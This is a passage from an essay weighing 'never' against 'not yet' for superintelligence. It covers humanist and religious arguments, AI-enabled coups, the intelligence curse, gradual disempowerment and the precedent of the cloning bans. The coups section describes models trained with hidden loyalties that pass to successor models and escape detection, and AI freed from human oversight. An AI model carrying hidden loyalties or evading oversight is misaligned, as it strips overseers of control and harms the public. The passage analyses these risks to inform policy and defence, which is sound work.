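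This is a problem for humanists because the combined system could itself be a superintelligence, even if people controlled it more easily than a single giant model. A government might become just as dependent on it. Aguirre concedes that networked tools might be powerful enough to bring back many of the same risks. The better tools substitute for superintelligence, the more they could threaten self-government and purpose in the same way.

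Tools could also be slower. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, acknowledges that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". Around 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence could prevent a third of those deaths, and tools needed 30 more years to do the same, the delay would lead to about 600 million more deaths. These numbers are only illustrative, but a loss of that size is hard to describe as "surprisingly little", the chapter's phrase for what humanity might give up.

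Keep the Future Human answers that cures would be of little use if AI led to global conflict or the collapse of society. That is a good answer while superintelligence is dangerous, but once someone has shown it to be safe, humanists would have to justify the delay by the harm to self-government or to humanity's place in the world. Harari's comment has the same limitation, because he prefers tools as a safer and more reliable way to get the benefits of AI. Moore calls superintelligent machines immoral as well as unnecessary, but in the same comment he describes them as machines "that nobody knows how to control".

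The case for a permanent ban also assumes that tools will always meet people's needs. People in 2026 can't know what their descendants will need in 2300, so the claim that superintelligence is unnecessary is a much stronger argument for waiting than for never building it.

### From "perhaps not ever" to "at least for a while"

Aguirre has revised his essay since first publishing it in November 2023, and its best-known phrases suggest that he softened his position. In the February 2024 version, he writes near the beginning that companies should not push AI to the next level: "Not now, perhaps not ever." He ends the essay with the same words, this time about superhuman general-purpose AI. In the March 2025 version, *Keep the Future Human*, he asks what people can do if they choose not to let machines supplant humanity, "at least for a while!"

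The difference is much smaller in context. The earlier version includes a "perhaps", and its stated aim is to stop humanity from irrevocably opening the gate "in the next few years". Aguirre wants an indefinite limit on computation, but he would let an international agency raise it if that were safe and advisable, for example after developers had provided provable guarantees. Just before the closing appeal, he says that humanity can always decide to go further, with strong safety guarantees and after a meaningful global dialogue. The 2025 version repeats that assurance almost word for word but ends with a call to close the gates to AGI and superintelligence. "At least for a while" is an aside at the start of the chapter on tools and doesn't propose a length for the ban.

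The example computation limit changed more. The earlier version treated about 10²⁵ operations, roughly what GPT-4 needed, as a possible boundary between AI that competes with humans and AI that surpasses them. In 2025 Aguirre used a training limit of 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. He had warned that nobody knew whether the real threshold would be the next generation of AI or the one after that. The higher limit is easier to defend now that developers have gone well beyond GPT-4 without humans losing control of the future, but the change also shows how hard it is to locate the threshold in advance.

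Aguirre doesn't argue for "never" in either version. He does use humanist language, warning that even the best outcome could turn people into "spoiled children" whose machines think, plan and decide for them. But in 2025 he also writes that people may one day decide that "running the world is better left to the machines", if they are convinced that the machines would do a better job and treat them well. A humanist who says "never" would have to reject that decision even if people were convinced of both.

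## Religious arguments against ever building superintelligence

A religious believer can argue, as a humanist can't, that humanity has no right to let machines run the world because the world belongs to God. In Genesis, God puts the first humans in a garden to "till" and "keep" it. On this reading, humans are like tenants, who can't give away the landlord's garden even to an excellent gardener. Someone who accepts this could reject giving machines control even if everyone on Earth had voted for it.

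The stories behind these arguments are mostly in the Hebrew Bible, which Jews and Christians share. The Catholic Church has applied these stories to AI in two recent documents. Two Vatican departments wrote *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note that Pope Francis approved. Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026 and published it ten days later. It is an encyclical, a papal letter with much more authority than the note.

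### Looking after the earth

The Vatican teaches that God gave humans a unique role, to cultivate the world and care for it. It also holds that a machine can't be a moral agent, someone who chooses freely and answers for the consequences. Together these claims give the strongest religious argument for "never":

1. God gave humans the task of looking after the earth.
2. Only a moral agent can take on that task.
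3. A machine can't be a moral agent, however capable it is.
4. Humans who let a superintelligence run the world would therefore be deserting their task, because a machine can't take it over from them.

The Vatican comes close to applying this argument to superintelligence. It observes that people increasingly hand control of the world's resources to machines, and it quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine".

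If the premises are true, no safety research could justify building what Aguirre calls a sovereign superintelligence and putting it in charge. The third premise is the hardest to defend to outsiders. The Vatican bases it on conscience, which it thinks machines lack. On this view, even a machine that gave flawless moral advice and always followed it would not have a conscience, so no experiment could settle the question.

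The argument has less force against an obedient superintelligence, because people would still direct the work, as a farmer does with a tractor. But the Vatican wants people to keep ultimate responsibility for AI's decisions, which would be hard if they couldn't understand the reasons for those decisions.

### The image of God

According to Genesis, God made humans in his own image. Opponents of superintelligence could argue that people should not make something greater than that image. Whether the argument works depends on what the image is, and theologians disagree about that. Noreen Herzfeld's *In Our Image* (2002), a book on AI and theology, sorts their answers into three kinds, which identify the image with human capacities such as reason, the human role of ruling and tending the earth, or people's relationships with God and one another.

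The argument looks strongest if the image of God in humans is reason, as Augustine thought. A machine that reasoned better than any human might then seem more like God than humans are. The Vatican avoids this conclusion by saying that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body and moral life, while a machine's consists only in the tasks it can do. Tornielli (2025) writes in *AI*, an article in the Vatican's newspaper, that AI performs tasks but isn't capable of thinking.

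This leaves open whether machines will outdo people. The Vatican allows in a footnote that a future AGI might appear truly intelligent, but insists that it would still be "functional in nature". Superintelligence is defined only by performance, so a machine could meet the definition, and kill everyone, without thinking in the Church's sense.

The Vatican's account of human worth also makes it harder to argue for a ban. It holds that a person's worth doesn't depend on skills or achievements, so an unconscious patient has as much as anyone else. If that is right, a machine that is better than people at everything would not reduce anyone's worth. Such a machine might tempt people to value one another by their output, which the Vatican warns against, but that is a reason to resist the temptation rather than ban the machine. A secular humanist who bases human worth on ability has more to fear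 from that machine.

If being made in God's image means having the role of tending the earth, a superintelligence could displace humans from that role, which brings back the argument about stewardship. If it means having a relationship with God, a machine can distract people from that relationship but can't take it over.

### Idols that answer back

Putting something humans have made in God's place is idolatry, which the Bible repeatedly forbids. The psalmist mocked idols because they have mouths but can't speak. The Vatican thinks AI may be more seductive than the old idols because it can speak, or at least seems to. The Vatican also warns that people who look to AI as something greater than themselves would really be worshipping humanity, and would become enslaved to their own work.

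The worry has some basis. Kurzweil answered the question of whether God exists with "not yet". In the 2010s the engineer Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future to promote the worship of a god based on AI.

The sin in idolatry is the worship. The Israelites made the golden calf out of their earrings, and the Bible condemns their worship of it but doesn't go on to forbid earrings. In *Superintelligence May Be Smart, but it Will Never Be Divine* (2025), the president of the D. L. Moody Center, a Christian organisation, argues that even a superintelligence would pale beside God's omniscience, and wants Christians to keep it in perspective. They could follow that advice even if a superintelligence were built.

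The story of the bronze serpent is a better precedent for a ban. Moses made the serpent on God's instructions, and Israelites with snakebites looked at it and lived. Centuries later people were burning incense to it, and King Hezekiah broke it to pieces. So even a useful, God-given object may have to be destroyed if people won't stop worshipping it. To extend this to superintelligence, someone would have to show that worship would be common and that nothing milder than a ban would prevent it. Since people might also worship a much weaker chatbot, the argument gives no special reason to single out superintelligence.

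### Babel and the wall

In the story of Babel, people who share one language start building a tower to reach heaven and make a name for themselves. God sees that nothing they plan will now be impossible, so he confuses their language and scatters them. The obvious moral for AI is that humans shouldn't try to build their way up to God's level.

Leo reads the Babel story differently. Throughout *Magnifica Humanitas* he pairs it with the story of Nehemiah, who led the people of Jerusalem in rebuilding the city's walls. Babel stands for a project that a few people direct in pursuit of power and efficiency, while the wall stands for one that many people discuss and share in for the common good. Leo's alternative to Babel is therefore to build in a different way, not to stop building, and he tells readers not to be afraid "to get our hands dirty on the 'construction site' of our time".

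On this reading, the story of Babel means "not like this". A few companies racing each other to superintelligence look much like Babel, but a slow project with wide public consent might look more like Nehemiah's wall. A stricter reader can reply that God stopped the builders because of what a united humanity could do, not because they had consulted too few people. This argument supports "never", but it also seems to count against eradicating smallpox, which took worldwide cooperation.

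Leo thinks creatures have proper limits. He criticises transhumanism because he thinks people grow through their limits, and that building for the common good means accepting human weakness rather than treating it as an error to correct.

The appeal to limits is less useful against superintelligence itself, which needn't alter anyone's body or mind. Doctors also treat some weaknesses as errors, and the Church supports that work by running hospitals. Leo objects to the belief that a full life means having more, removing uncertainty and "exerting total control". Many people in the AI industry may hold that belief, but someone could want a superintelligence just to cure malaria.

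### What Leo asks for

Leo doesn't ask for a ban. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" don't appear in his encyclical. He doesn't consider technology intrinsically evil, though he denies that it is ever neutral. The Week's *Vatican issues landmark AI Encyclical* (2026) notes that he doesn't call for a halt to technological progress. According to PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026), he wants robust regulation and wants developers to put the common good before profit. He also mentions "a slower pace in adopting AI", but only "at times", and slower adoption wouldn't necessarily slow the building of superintelligence.

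Pope Leo's most striking demand is that people "disarm" AI. Levin, in *Pope Leo’s First AI Encyclical*, reads this as direct support for international work on AGI safety, but Leo writes nothing that specific. He wants to free AI from a mentality of armed competition, which he sees in war, in economic life and in the contest over people's minds. At the launch, he warned that peace is at risk when technology weakens people's critical sense, according to the USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. Levin reports that he also said there that AI must be "at the service of all", like nuclear energy. That comparison fits "not like this" much better than "never", since a country can give up nuclear weapons and still use nuclear power.

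Other passages affect how a ban should work. Leo calls for a shared framework, including at the international level, to curb the technological arms race. He also thinks it isn't enough to align AI with human values if the few people who control it choose those values without discussion or shared standards. A Catholic could infer that nobody should build even a well-aligned superintelligence before the public has had a say, which would be a religious argument for requiring public buy-in.

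Leo comes nearest to "never" in his discussion of war, where he rules out entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to AI and names no condition that would make it acceptable. If the principle holds outside war, it forbids giving a superintelligence the final say over decisions that people can't undo. It doesn't forbid building one that only advises, though the decision to build it might itself be irreversible.

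Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* criticizes Pope Leo XIV for ignoring AGI and the catastrophic risks that leading scientists attach to it. It also quotes Dean Ball, who thought Leo should have considered what people should do once they are no longer the smartest entities on the planet. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Haggstrom was ready to forgive other shortcomings for the sake of an alliance against reckless developers, but he thought Leo's silence about extinction from a misaligned superintelligence was a worse flaw.

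Transformer points out that the Vatican had done better sixteen months earlier in *Antiqua et Nova*, which mentions superintelligence and says that the possible threat to humanity's survival "demands serious attention". But it calls misuse by malicious people the more pressing concern. It recommends judging each application of AI by whether it serves human dignity, and responding as its effects become clearer. This is sensible for a hospital's diagnostic software, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, superintelligence would leave nobody alive to respond.

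The Vatican says "never" to some technology. It repeats Francis's call to prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, and his rule that no machine "should ever choose to take the life of a human being". It also wants a clear stand against all applications that inherently threaten human life and dignity. Superintelligence might belong in that category, but the Vatican doesn't put it there. Paolo Benanti, a papal adviser on AI who signed the 2025 Statement, wrote in Transformer that nobody should be allowed to develop superintelligence "without sufficient oversight", which is a condition a developer could try to meet.

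### "Unacceptably dangerous and immoral"

Evangelical leaders in the United States published a Statement of Principles on AI in 2019. They expected AI to bring "unprecedented possibilities", along with risks if people used it without wisdom and care (Christianity Today, 2019). They wrote of future AI that "God alone has the power to create life".

A reply published by Peaceful Science objected that this seemed to make artificial minds either impossible or immoral. It pointed out that Christians don't take the phrase to forbid having children or making new viruses in a laboratory. The objection is a good one, because if only God can create life, then whatever engineers build isn't life in that sense, and they haven't done anything reserved for God. The Talmud tells of a sage, Rava, who created a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira spoke to the man, got no answer and told him to return to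 his dust, but the passage doesn't condemn Rava for making him.

Johnnie Moore comes closer to "never" than the 2019 statement did. In March 2023 he echoed the open letter that asked for a six-month pause, Faithwire (2023) reported. That September he still wanted America to pause, reflect and offer moral leadership, according to Faithwire's *Why the Explosion of Artificial Intelligence Should Have Christians on Guard* (2023). By the time of the 2025 Statement, he was calling superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute.

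Moore calls superintelligent machines dangerous and immoral, but he doesn't explain why they would be immoral. If immorality is a separate charge, proving the machines safe would not answer it. But the danger may be his reason for calling them immoral, since gambling with everyone's life is immoral on almost any view. In that case, his objection would end if the machines were no longer dangerous. He doesn't object to AI in general, because he wants people to develop powerful tools "rapidly".

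Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, told the Future of Life Institute that a race to superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters" could undermine AI's potential to relieve suffering. He objects to rushing and to machines that people can't control. A slow project with clear moral limits and a working method of control would meet both objections, although Kim didn't say he would support one.

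Christians also disagree about whether a technology can be wrong in itself. The apologist Alex McFarland told Faithwire that technology is "generally amoral", and that Christians should worry because so much of the code comes from "Silicon Valley liberals". On that view, better programmers could solve the problem, so there is no case for a permanent ban. Leo's view that technology is never neutral leaves room for a permanent ban, since a design could be wrong no matter who wrote or used it.

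### Refusing the whole Machine

Paul Kingsnorth, an English writer who joined the Orthodox Church in 2021, rejects far more than superintelligence. In *Against the Machine* (2025) he treats modern technology, commerce and state power as parts of one "Machine", which cuts people off from nature, place and God and replaces them with human will. He thinks the Machine has been heading towards AI all along. In earlier essays he also wondered whether the people building AI are giving a body to a real and malign spiritual power.

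Kingsnorth's position is a true "never", because a proof of safety would not answer his objections. An obedient superintelligence would carry out human will more thoroughly than any earlier machine, which is what he dislikes, and good test results would hardly reassure him about a malign spirit.

Kingsnorth's objection to the Machine also covers smartphones and coding assistants, and it would include Moore's tools for curing diseases. Anyone who wants a law against superintelligence in particular therefore needs another argument for drawing the line there. People who doubt the claim about spirits also have no way to check it. Kingsnorth's own remedy is largely personal. He recommends a kind of asceticism, in which people decide what technology they will refuse and then keep to that decision.

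### The religious case for building

Believers who want to build superintelligence can also draw on *Antiqua et Nova*. The Vatican regards science and technology as part of humanity's "collaboration" with God in perfecting creation, and technological progress as part of God's plan. The document quotes a verse from the Book of Sirach, from a passage praising doctors and medicines, which says that God gave people skill so that he might be glorified in his works. If a safe superintelligence could save children whom no doctor or narrow tool could help, a Christian who refused to build it would look a lot like the priest who walked past the wounded man in the parable of the Good Samaritan.

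In another parable, a master leaves money with three servants and condemns the one who buried his share in the ground out of fear. Believers who say "never" can answer that the other two servants risked only money, whereas the builders of superintelligence would risk every life on Earth. If somebody made superintelligence safe, that answer would no longer work, and these believers would have to show that building it is wrong in itself.

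If religious opponents could show that building superintelligence is wrong whatever its benefits, their ban would be much harder to weaken than a humanist one. The Catholic Church holds that the means matter morally as well as the ends, and it rejects IVF however badly a couple wants a child. A believer with such a rule doesn't have to weigh cures against self-government, so no new estimate of the number of lives at stake would change her mind. The argument from stewardship can supply such a rule, but only against a superintelligence that people put in charge.

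Peter Thiel, a billionaire investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, attacks the ban on religious grounds. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he spoke about the Antichrist, the deceiver whom some Christians expect to rule the world before its end. Thiel thinks such a figure would gain power by talking constantly about catastrophe, including from AI, and by promising peace and safety. Frightened people would then accept a world government that could stop science. He named Yudkowsky as an example of this type. Thiel has a stake in the question because Palantir sells AI software.

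Even someone who rejects his theology can see that a permanent worldwide ban needs a permanent enforcer. Catholics have a similar worry based on subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level that can handle them properly. Leo stresses this principle in the same encyclical that calls for an international framework.

But a treaty isn't a world government. Nearly every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and accepts its inspectors, and each still governs itself. A ban on superintelligence might need closer surveillance, especially if it restricted research into algorithms. Thiel's warning is therefore a good reason to limit the enforcers' powers, but not to build superintelligence, because a ruler who wanted to control the world would find an obedient superintelligence far more useful than inspectors.

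## The argument from concentrated power

A ruler today needs help from many people to control a country. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to run the ministries, and workers have to produce something the state can tax. An obedient superintelligence could do all of this, so whoever it obeyed could control a country without these people.

Solving alignment makes this danger worse, at least if alignment means obeying the makers. A superintelligence built on a dictator's orders would threaten everyone else whether or not it was aligned, but the dictator himself would be safe from one that reliably obeyed him.

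The full argument for a permanent ban has four premises:

1. Even dictators have always depended on many other people, who could refuse to cooperate.
2. An obedient superintelligence could replace those people, and it wouldn't refuse.
3. The people it obeyed could therefore hold power against everyone else's wishes, perhaps for as long as they liked.
4. No institution could ever hold that power safely for good.

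Someone who accepts every premise except the last should oppose building superintelligence under present institutions, but could change their mind if institutions improved.

### Coups that need only a few people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the most sudden version of the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coup plotters normally need accomplices, and any accomplice might talk. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 officers and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If AI did most of the work and only ten people had to know, the chance would be about 90%. Real officers don't decide independently of one another, but the example shows how much protection comes from a coup needing many people.

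Davidson and his co-authors describe three routes to a takeover. First, a head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer to him personally. Second, someone inside an AI company could train a model to secretly serve him while appearing to serve its customers. Armies and ministries would then adopt it, and it could pass the same loyalty on to the models it helped to build. Developers can't read a model's goals from its parameters, so they might not find the loyalty in time. Third, the few people who control the most capable systems could keep them for themselves and use them to design weapons, hack their opponents and plan the takeover.

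The plotters would also risk an AI takeover. To seize power this way, they would have to arm AI systems and free them from human oversight, and a misaligned system would need the same two things to take over.

The paper recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders audit models for secret loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the strongest systems. Davidson and his co-authors think leaders have a reason to agree to such rules early, because none of them yet knows who would be on the losing side. These measures all fit a "not yet" position, and some could begin without a ban.

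### Losing leverage without a coup

People could also lose their power without anyone plotting to take it. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AGI to oil. Most governments rely on taxing what people earn, so they have a selfish reason to build schools and roads and to run honest courts. A government funded by oil has much less reason to do so. Countries rich in natural resources often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse.

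Drago and Laine expect AGI to have a similar effect, in these steps:

1. Companies stop hiring junior staff, because AI does the work better and for less. As AI improves, they replace more senior staff too.
2. Owners of data centres, energy and land can turn money directly into skilled work, so people without capital lose their main source of bargaining power.
3. Governments collect most of their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use their systems.
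4. Spending on ordinary people no longer pays for itself, and a government that does it anyway risks falling behind its rivals.

They suggest watching where governments get their money. In the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75% from oil.

Drago and Laine argue that what the machines make could still have buyers if most people had no income, because companies and governments could trade with one another and the rich have projects of their own, such as colonising Mars.

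Their own examples show that the curse isn't inevitable. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned about the same per person from natural resources, and an autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 for each citizen.

Drago and Laine think neither success would be easy to repeat. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. Research they cite on Gulf monarchies suggests that rulers like Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. A ruler with AI surveillance and autonomous drones would have less to fear and could stop being generous. They also expect the curse to be stronger with AI than with oil, because oil runs out and takes workers to extract.

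The comparison with Norway still matters for the choice between "not yet" and "never". If a country can escape the resource curse by having good institutions before the money arrives, it might escape the intelligence curse the same way. Voters could insist on owning a share of the AI economy while they still had leverage, but it is much less clear that they could enforce the arrangement fifty years later.

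Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry beyond money in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run. The second reason is easy to overlook because these systems have always needed people.

In the United States, wages and other payments for work make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI did the work, most people would lose the income that lets them influence what the economy produces. Human police restrain a government because officers can refuse an order and because the government has to avoid mistreating the communities they come from. Automated police would remove both restraints. Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that destroyed its believers used to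 die out with them, but AI systems could go on spreading it.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that when one of these systems is used to correct another, people come to depend more on the one doing the correcting. For example, if AI takes people's jobs, the government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes.

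In this process, managers and ministers would hand over decisions to AI systems because rivals who did so were winning. Eventually even the people nominally in charge would have little influence, so no human tyrant needs to emerge. Each AI system could do exactly what its user asked, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems isn't enough. The milder outcome they describe is a rich society in which people live comfortably but decide nothing important. In the worse one, machines bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford to live.

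*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, faults gradual accounts for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. The criticism is fair, because tens of millions of people who had lost their jobs might strike, riot or elect a government that closed the data centres. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that companies growing rich from AI would use the money to influence governments and public opinion. They could be right, but companies have lost such fights before, and a visible economic collapse would give people a clear reason to act.

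Neither the intelligence curse nor gradual disempowerment requires superintelligence. AI that matched skilled workers, together with robots for the physical jobs, would be enough. A ban that allowed everything short of superintelligence would leave much of this danger in place. Anyone who wants a ban mainly because of concentrated power has a reason to ban AGI too, and perhaps to restrict some of the tool AI that a secret police would find useful.

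### Ways to share the power

One proposed solution is to put superintelligence under shared international control. Several governments could each hold a key, so that the system carried out an important order only if, say, four out of five agreed. A dictator who took over one government could achieve little alone, but the five could still agree to rule everybody else. Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent, since the treaty that limits their spread recognises five nuclear powers and all five still have their weapons. A monopoly on superintelligence would be worse, because its holders could decide which inventions the rest of the world got. The arrangement would also have to stop the country where the machine was located from seizing the building and shutting the other governments out.

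Drago and Laine prefer to spread the power out. They would give ordinary people AI systems that take orders only from them, and would build technology that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. They see an encouraging precedent in ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with chariots and bronze weapons could dominate everyone else. Iron was common enough to equip whole armies, so power spread more widely. The lesson is useful, but the most capable AI so far looks more like bronze, because it runs on expensive chips in huge data centres.

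Competition between many superintelligences would make a single ruler less likely, but it would also drive the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. And if millions of people each owned a superintelligence, one of them might use it to create a plague. Drago and Laine propose hardening the world against such attacks first, which would take time and might not work.

The remaining way to avoid this problem is to align superintelligence with humanity as a whole. If that means obeying the majority, the majority could use it against everyone else. The system could instead serve everyone's interests by its own judgement, but then it would obey nobody. The argument about concentrated power would no longer apply, since no person would hold the power. But the machine would hold it, and humanists who care about self-government would object to that just as strongly.

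A more modest version might work better. The system would usually obey its operators but refuse certain orders, such as to rig an election, as a decent officer would. This would restore part of the check on power that automation removes, as long as nobody could retrain the system to follow those orders.

Governments may not accept machines that refuse orders. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Dean Ball discussed why AI's capacity for mass surveillance is so hard to govern, and a clash between Anthropic and the US Department of War over limits on the department's use of the company's AI. That dispute was about systems much weaker than superintelligence. It leaves an awkward choice between letting a private company decide how an elected government may use the country's most powerful technology and letting the government decide for itself.

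None of these arrangements existed in 2026, and each has a serious flaw. That is a good reason not to build superintelligence under present institutions, even if somebody solved the technical problem, but it doesn't show that people could never build better institutions. Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies that include measuring how much influence people still have, taxing AI revenue and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will work harder to get around a limit the more money it costs them. They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they treat this as a research problem, which makes it a reason for "not yet" rather than "never".

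### Safe for how long?

The writers who describe the danger most fully don't assert the fourth premise, that no institution could ever hold such power safely. Drago and Laine come closest. They write that "there is no recourse" if a single actor dominates the world through AI and turns out to be corrupt, or if a later handover of power goes wrong. But they are arguing against domination by one actor. They reject the choice between speeding technology up and slowing it down, and want to change which technologies people build.

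There is still a good case for the premise. Free countries sometimes become dictatorships, but dictatorships end too, which is part of why freedom survives. If a democracy collapses once every 200 years on average and takes 20 years to recover, its citizens are free about 91% of the time. But if a collapse can't be reversed, because the new ruler controls a superintelligence, the same rate of failure leaves about an 8% chance that the country is still free after 500 years. An institution that would be excellent by historical standards could therefore be far too unreliable when collapse is permanent.

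The failure rate might change, however, because a superintelligence could also protect a constitution, and it might detect a plot that human judges would miss. But somebody would have to decide whether people may change the rules it enforces. If they may, a faction could eventually change the rules in its own favour, but if the rules are fixed, people in the year 2500 would have to live under what a twenty-first-century committee wrote. Existing constitutions make amendments difficult but possible, which has worked imperfectly. It is hard to prove that no such compromise could work if a superintelligence enforced it, and just as hard to be confident that one would last.

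An optimist could add that a ruler who controlled a superintelligence might be kinder than past dictators. Many dictators have been cruel because they feared rivals, and he would have none. Feeding and housing everyone would also cost him almost nothing. This is possible, but people who seize power are not a random sample of humanity, and relying on his kindness would also mean relying on that of all his successors.

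The fourth premise is therefore plausible but unproven. Someone who finds it convincing can reasonably say "never", but their reason is a judgement about human institutions that could in principle stop being true if those institutions improved. Only someone who thinks such power is wrong in itself, however well it is used, has an objection that no institution could resolve.

### Would enforcing a ban create the same power?

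Dean Ball argues that people who fear concentrated power should also fear a ban. He thinks a national ban would achieve little, since somebody elsewhere would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. An effective ban would have to be global, and in Mowshowitz's account of the argument, it would end with a "global organization with essentially unchecked power". Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism.

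Scott Alexander asked in reply why even the enforcement Ball imagines would be worse than doing nothing, and Simeon pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. Mowshowitz thinks there are other choices besides building superintelligence as soon as possible and submitting to an unchecked world authority.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller answer in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, a page of their book's supplement. They argue that governments already regulate a huge number of things and have banned chemical weapons, so forbidding one more research programme would barely add to their power. Nuclear arms treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism. The most advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can find without searching anybody's home. Their treaty would also forbid all governments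 to build superintelligence, including those enforcing it.

The case against superintelligence relies on how many people could refuse to cooperate, so a ban can fairly be judged by the same test. A reader commenting on Persuasion observes that someone would need authority to decide what counts as the forbidden technology, who is breaking the rules and how to enforce them. These powers could be separated, with a treaty defining the technology, inspectors looking for violations and governments deciding together how to respond. Thousands of inspectors, judges and officials would have to go along with any abuse, and member countries could leave. When North Korea wanted nuclear weapons, it expelled inspectors in 2002 and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following year, and the inspectors had too little power to stop it.

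By this test, superintelligence would concentrate power far more than a ban that policed large data centres, because the people who controlled it would need almost nobody's cooperation, while the inspectors would need nearly everyone's. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Ball also worries about "power imbalances" if AI companies reach market values of $50 trillion, which is more than the United States produces in a year.

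The comparison becomes much closer if the ban has to last forever. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that if chips and algorithms keep improving, people might be able to do meaningful AI development on an ordinary laptop within ten years. They add that humanity doesn't have to allow those improvements, but preventing them means policing researchers as well as data centres.

Suppose the first superintelligence would take 10²⁸ operations to train, a figure chosen arbitrarily. If that requirement fell by two-thirds each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, it would drop below their treaty's monitoring limit of 10²² in less than 13 years. If restrictions on research slowed the fall to about 9% a year, reaching the limit would take roughly 150 years. Either way, a permanent ban would eventually have to cover small computers and perhaps private research, unless progress stopped completely.

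Yudkowsky and Soares don't defend a permanent ban, partly because of the draconian control they expect it to need. Their reassurance about state power therefore applies to a ban that starts now and eventually ends. People who say "never" can use that reassurance for the early decades but need a different answer for later ones.

Supporters of a permanent ban could still limit the power of those who enforce it. Building superintelligence could remain illegal for good, while the inspectors' powers expired every five years unless legislatures renewed them. Humans could carry out the inspections, even where AI surveillance would be cheaper, because people can refuse to spy on their neighbours. These limits would make the ban easier to break, and this drawback would grow as superintelligence became easier to build.

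If a laptop were ever enough to create a superintelligence, the choice would be between searching everyone's computer and letting anyone create one. As long as nobody knew how to make a superintelligence safe, the searches could be the lesser evil. But if alignment were solved, people who still supported the ban because of concentrated power would have to explain why a permanent surveillance agency was safer than a carefully shared superintelligence. They couldn't simply answer that no institution can safely hold great power forever, because the agency would be such an institution too.

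## Human cloning and other permanent bans as precedents

People who want superintelligence banned often point out that humanity has turned down technologies before. Aguirre lists human cloning, the engineering of inherited genes, eugenics and advanced biological weapons. Cloning is the most useful example here because lawmakers openly faced the choice between "not yet" and "never". In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. Within a year, an American commission had proposed a ban on human cloning that would expire, and European governments had signed a permanent one.

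### A ban with an expiry date

To clone an animal as the Scottish team did, scientists put the nucleus of a body cell into an egg that has had its nucleus removed. In reproductive cloning, they place the resulting embryo in a womb, where it may grow into a genetic copy of the donor. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, they keep the embryo in the laboratory and take stem cells from it.

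In *Recommendations of the Commission* (1997), the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission called it morally unacceptable "at this time" for anyone to try to clone a child. Its members agreed on this because the technique wasn't safe, but they did not settle whether cloning would harm children psychologically or damage society's values. They considered it "for the moment, an open question" whether the country should eventually allow cloning or ban it permanently, so they recommended a federal ban that would expire after three to five years, with a report on the science and ethics due before then.

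This was a "not yet" position with an expiry date instead of a safety test. If Congress did nothing, the ban would end even if cloning was still dangerous.

President Clinton proposed a bill to ban human cloning for five years. Notes in the files of the White House Domestic Policy Council list the time limit as one of the bill's strengths, because public views on artificial insemination, heart transplants and test-tube babies had already changed. Campaigners at what is now the ETC Group replied that "a five year ban is no ban at all". They expected it to expire just as commercial cloning became possible, leaving a new president and Congress to deal with the moral question.

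Those who objected to putting an expiry date on a cloning ban were too pessimistic about the science, since nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned child. But their objection was sound, because a fixed date protects people only if the danger has passed by then. A superintelligence ban with an expiry date would have the same problem, since nobody can know in advance when alignment will be solved.

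Congress didn't pass Clinton's bill or its rivals. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* describes two of the rival bills, both from early 1998. Senator Dianne Feinstein's would have put a ten-year ban on implanting cloned embryos, while Senator Ben Nighthorse Campbell's would have banned cloning for research as well.

### Bans with no end date

UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) gives reproductive cloning as an example of practices "contrary to human dignity", which states should not permit. It sets no date or condition for lifting the ban, but it isn't legally binding. UNESCO's members were less sure about changes to inherited genes, and asked a committee to advise on whether these might also violate dignity.

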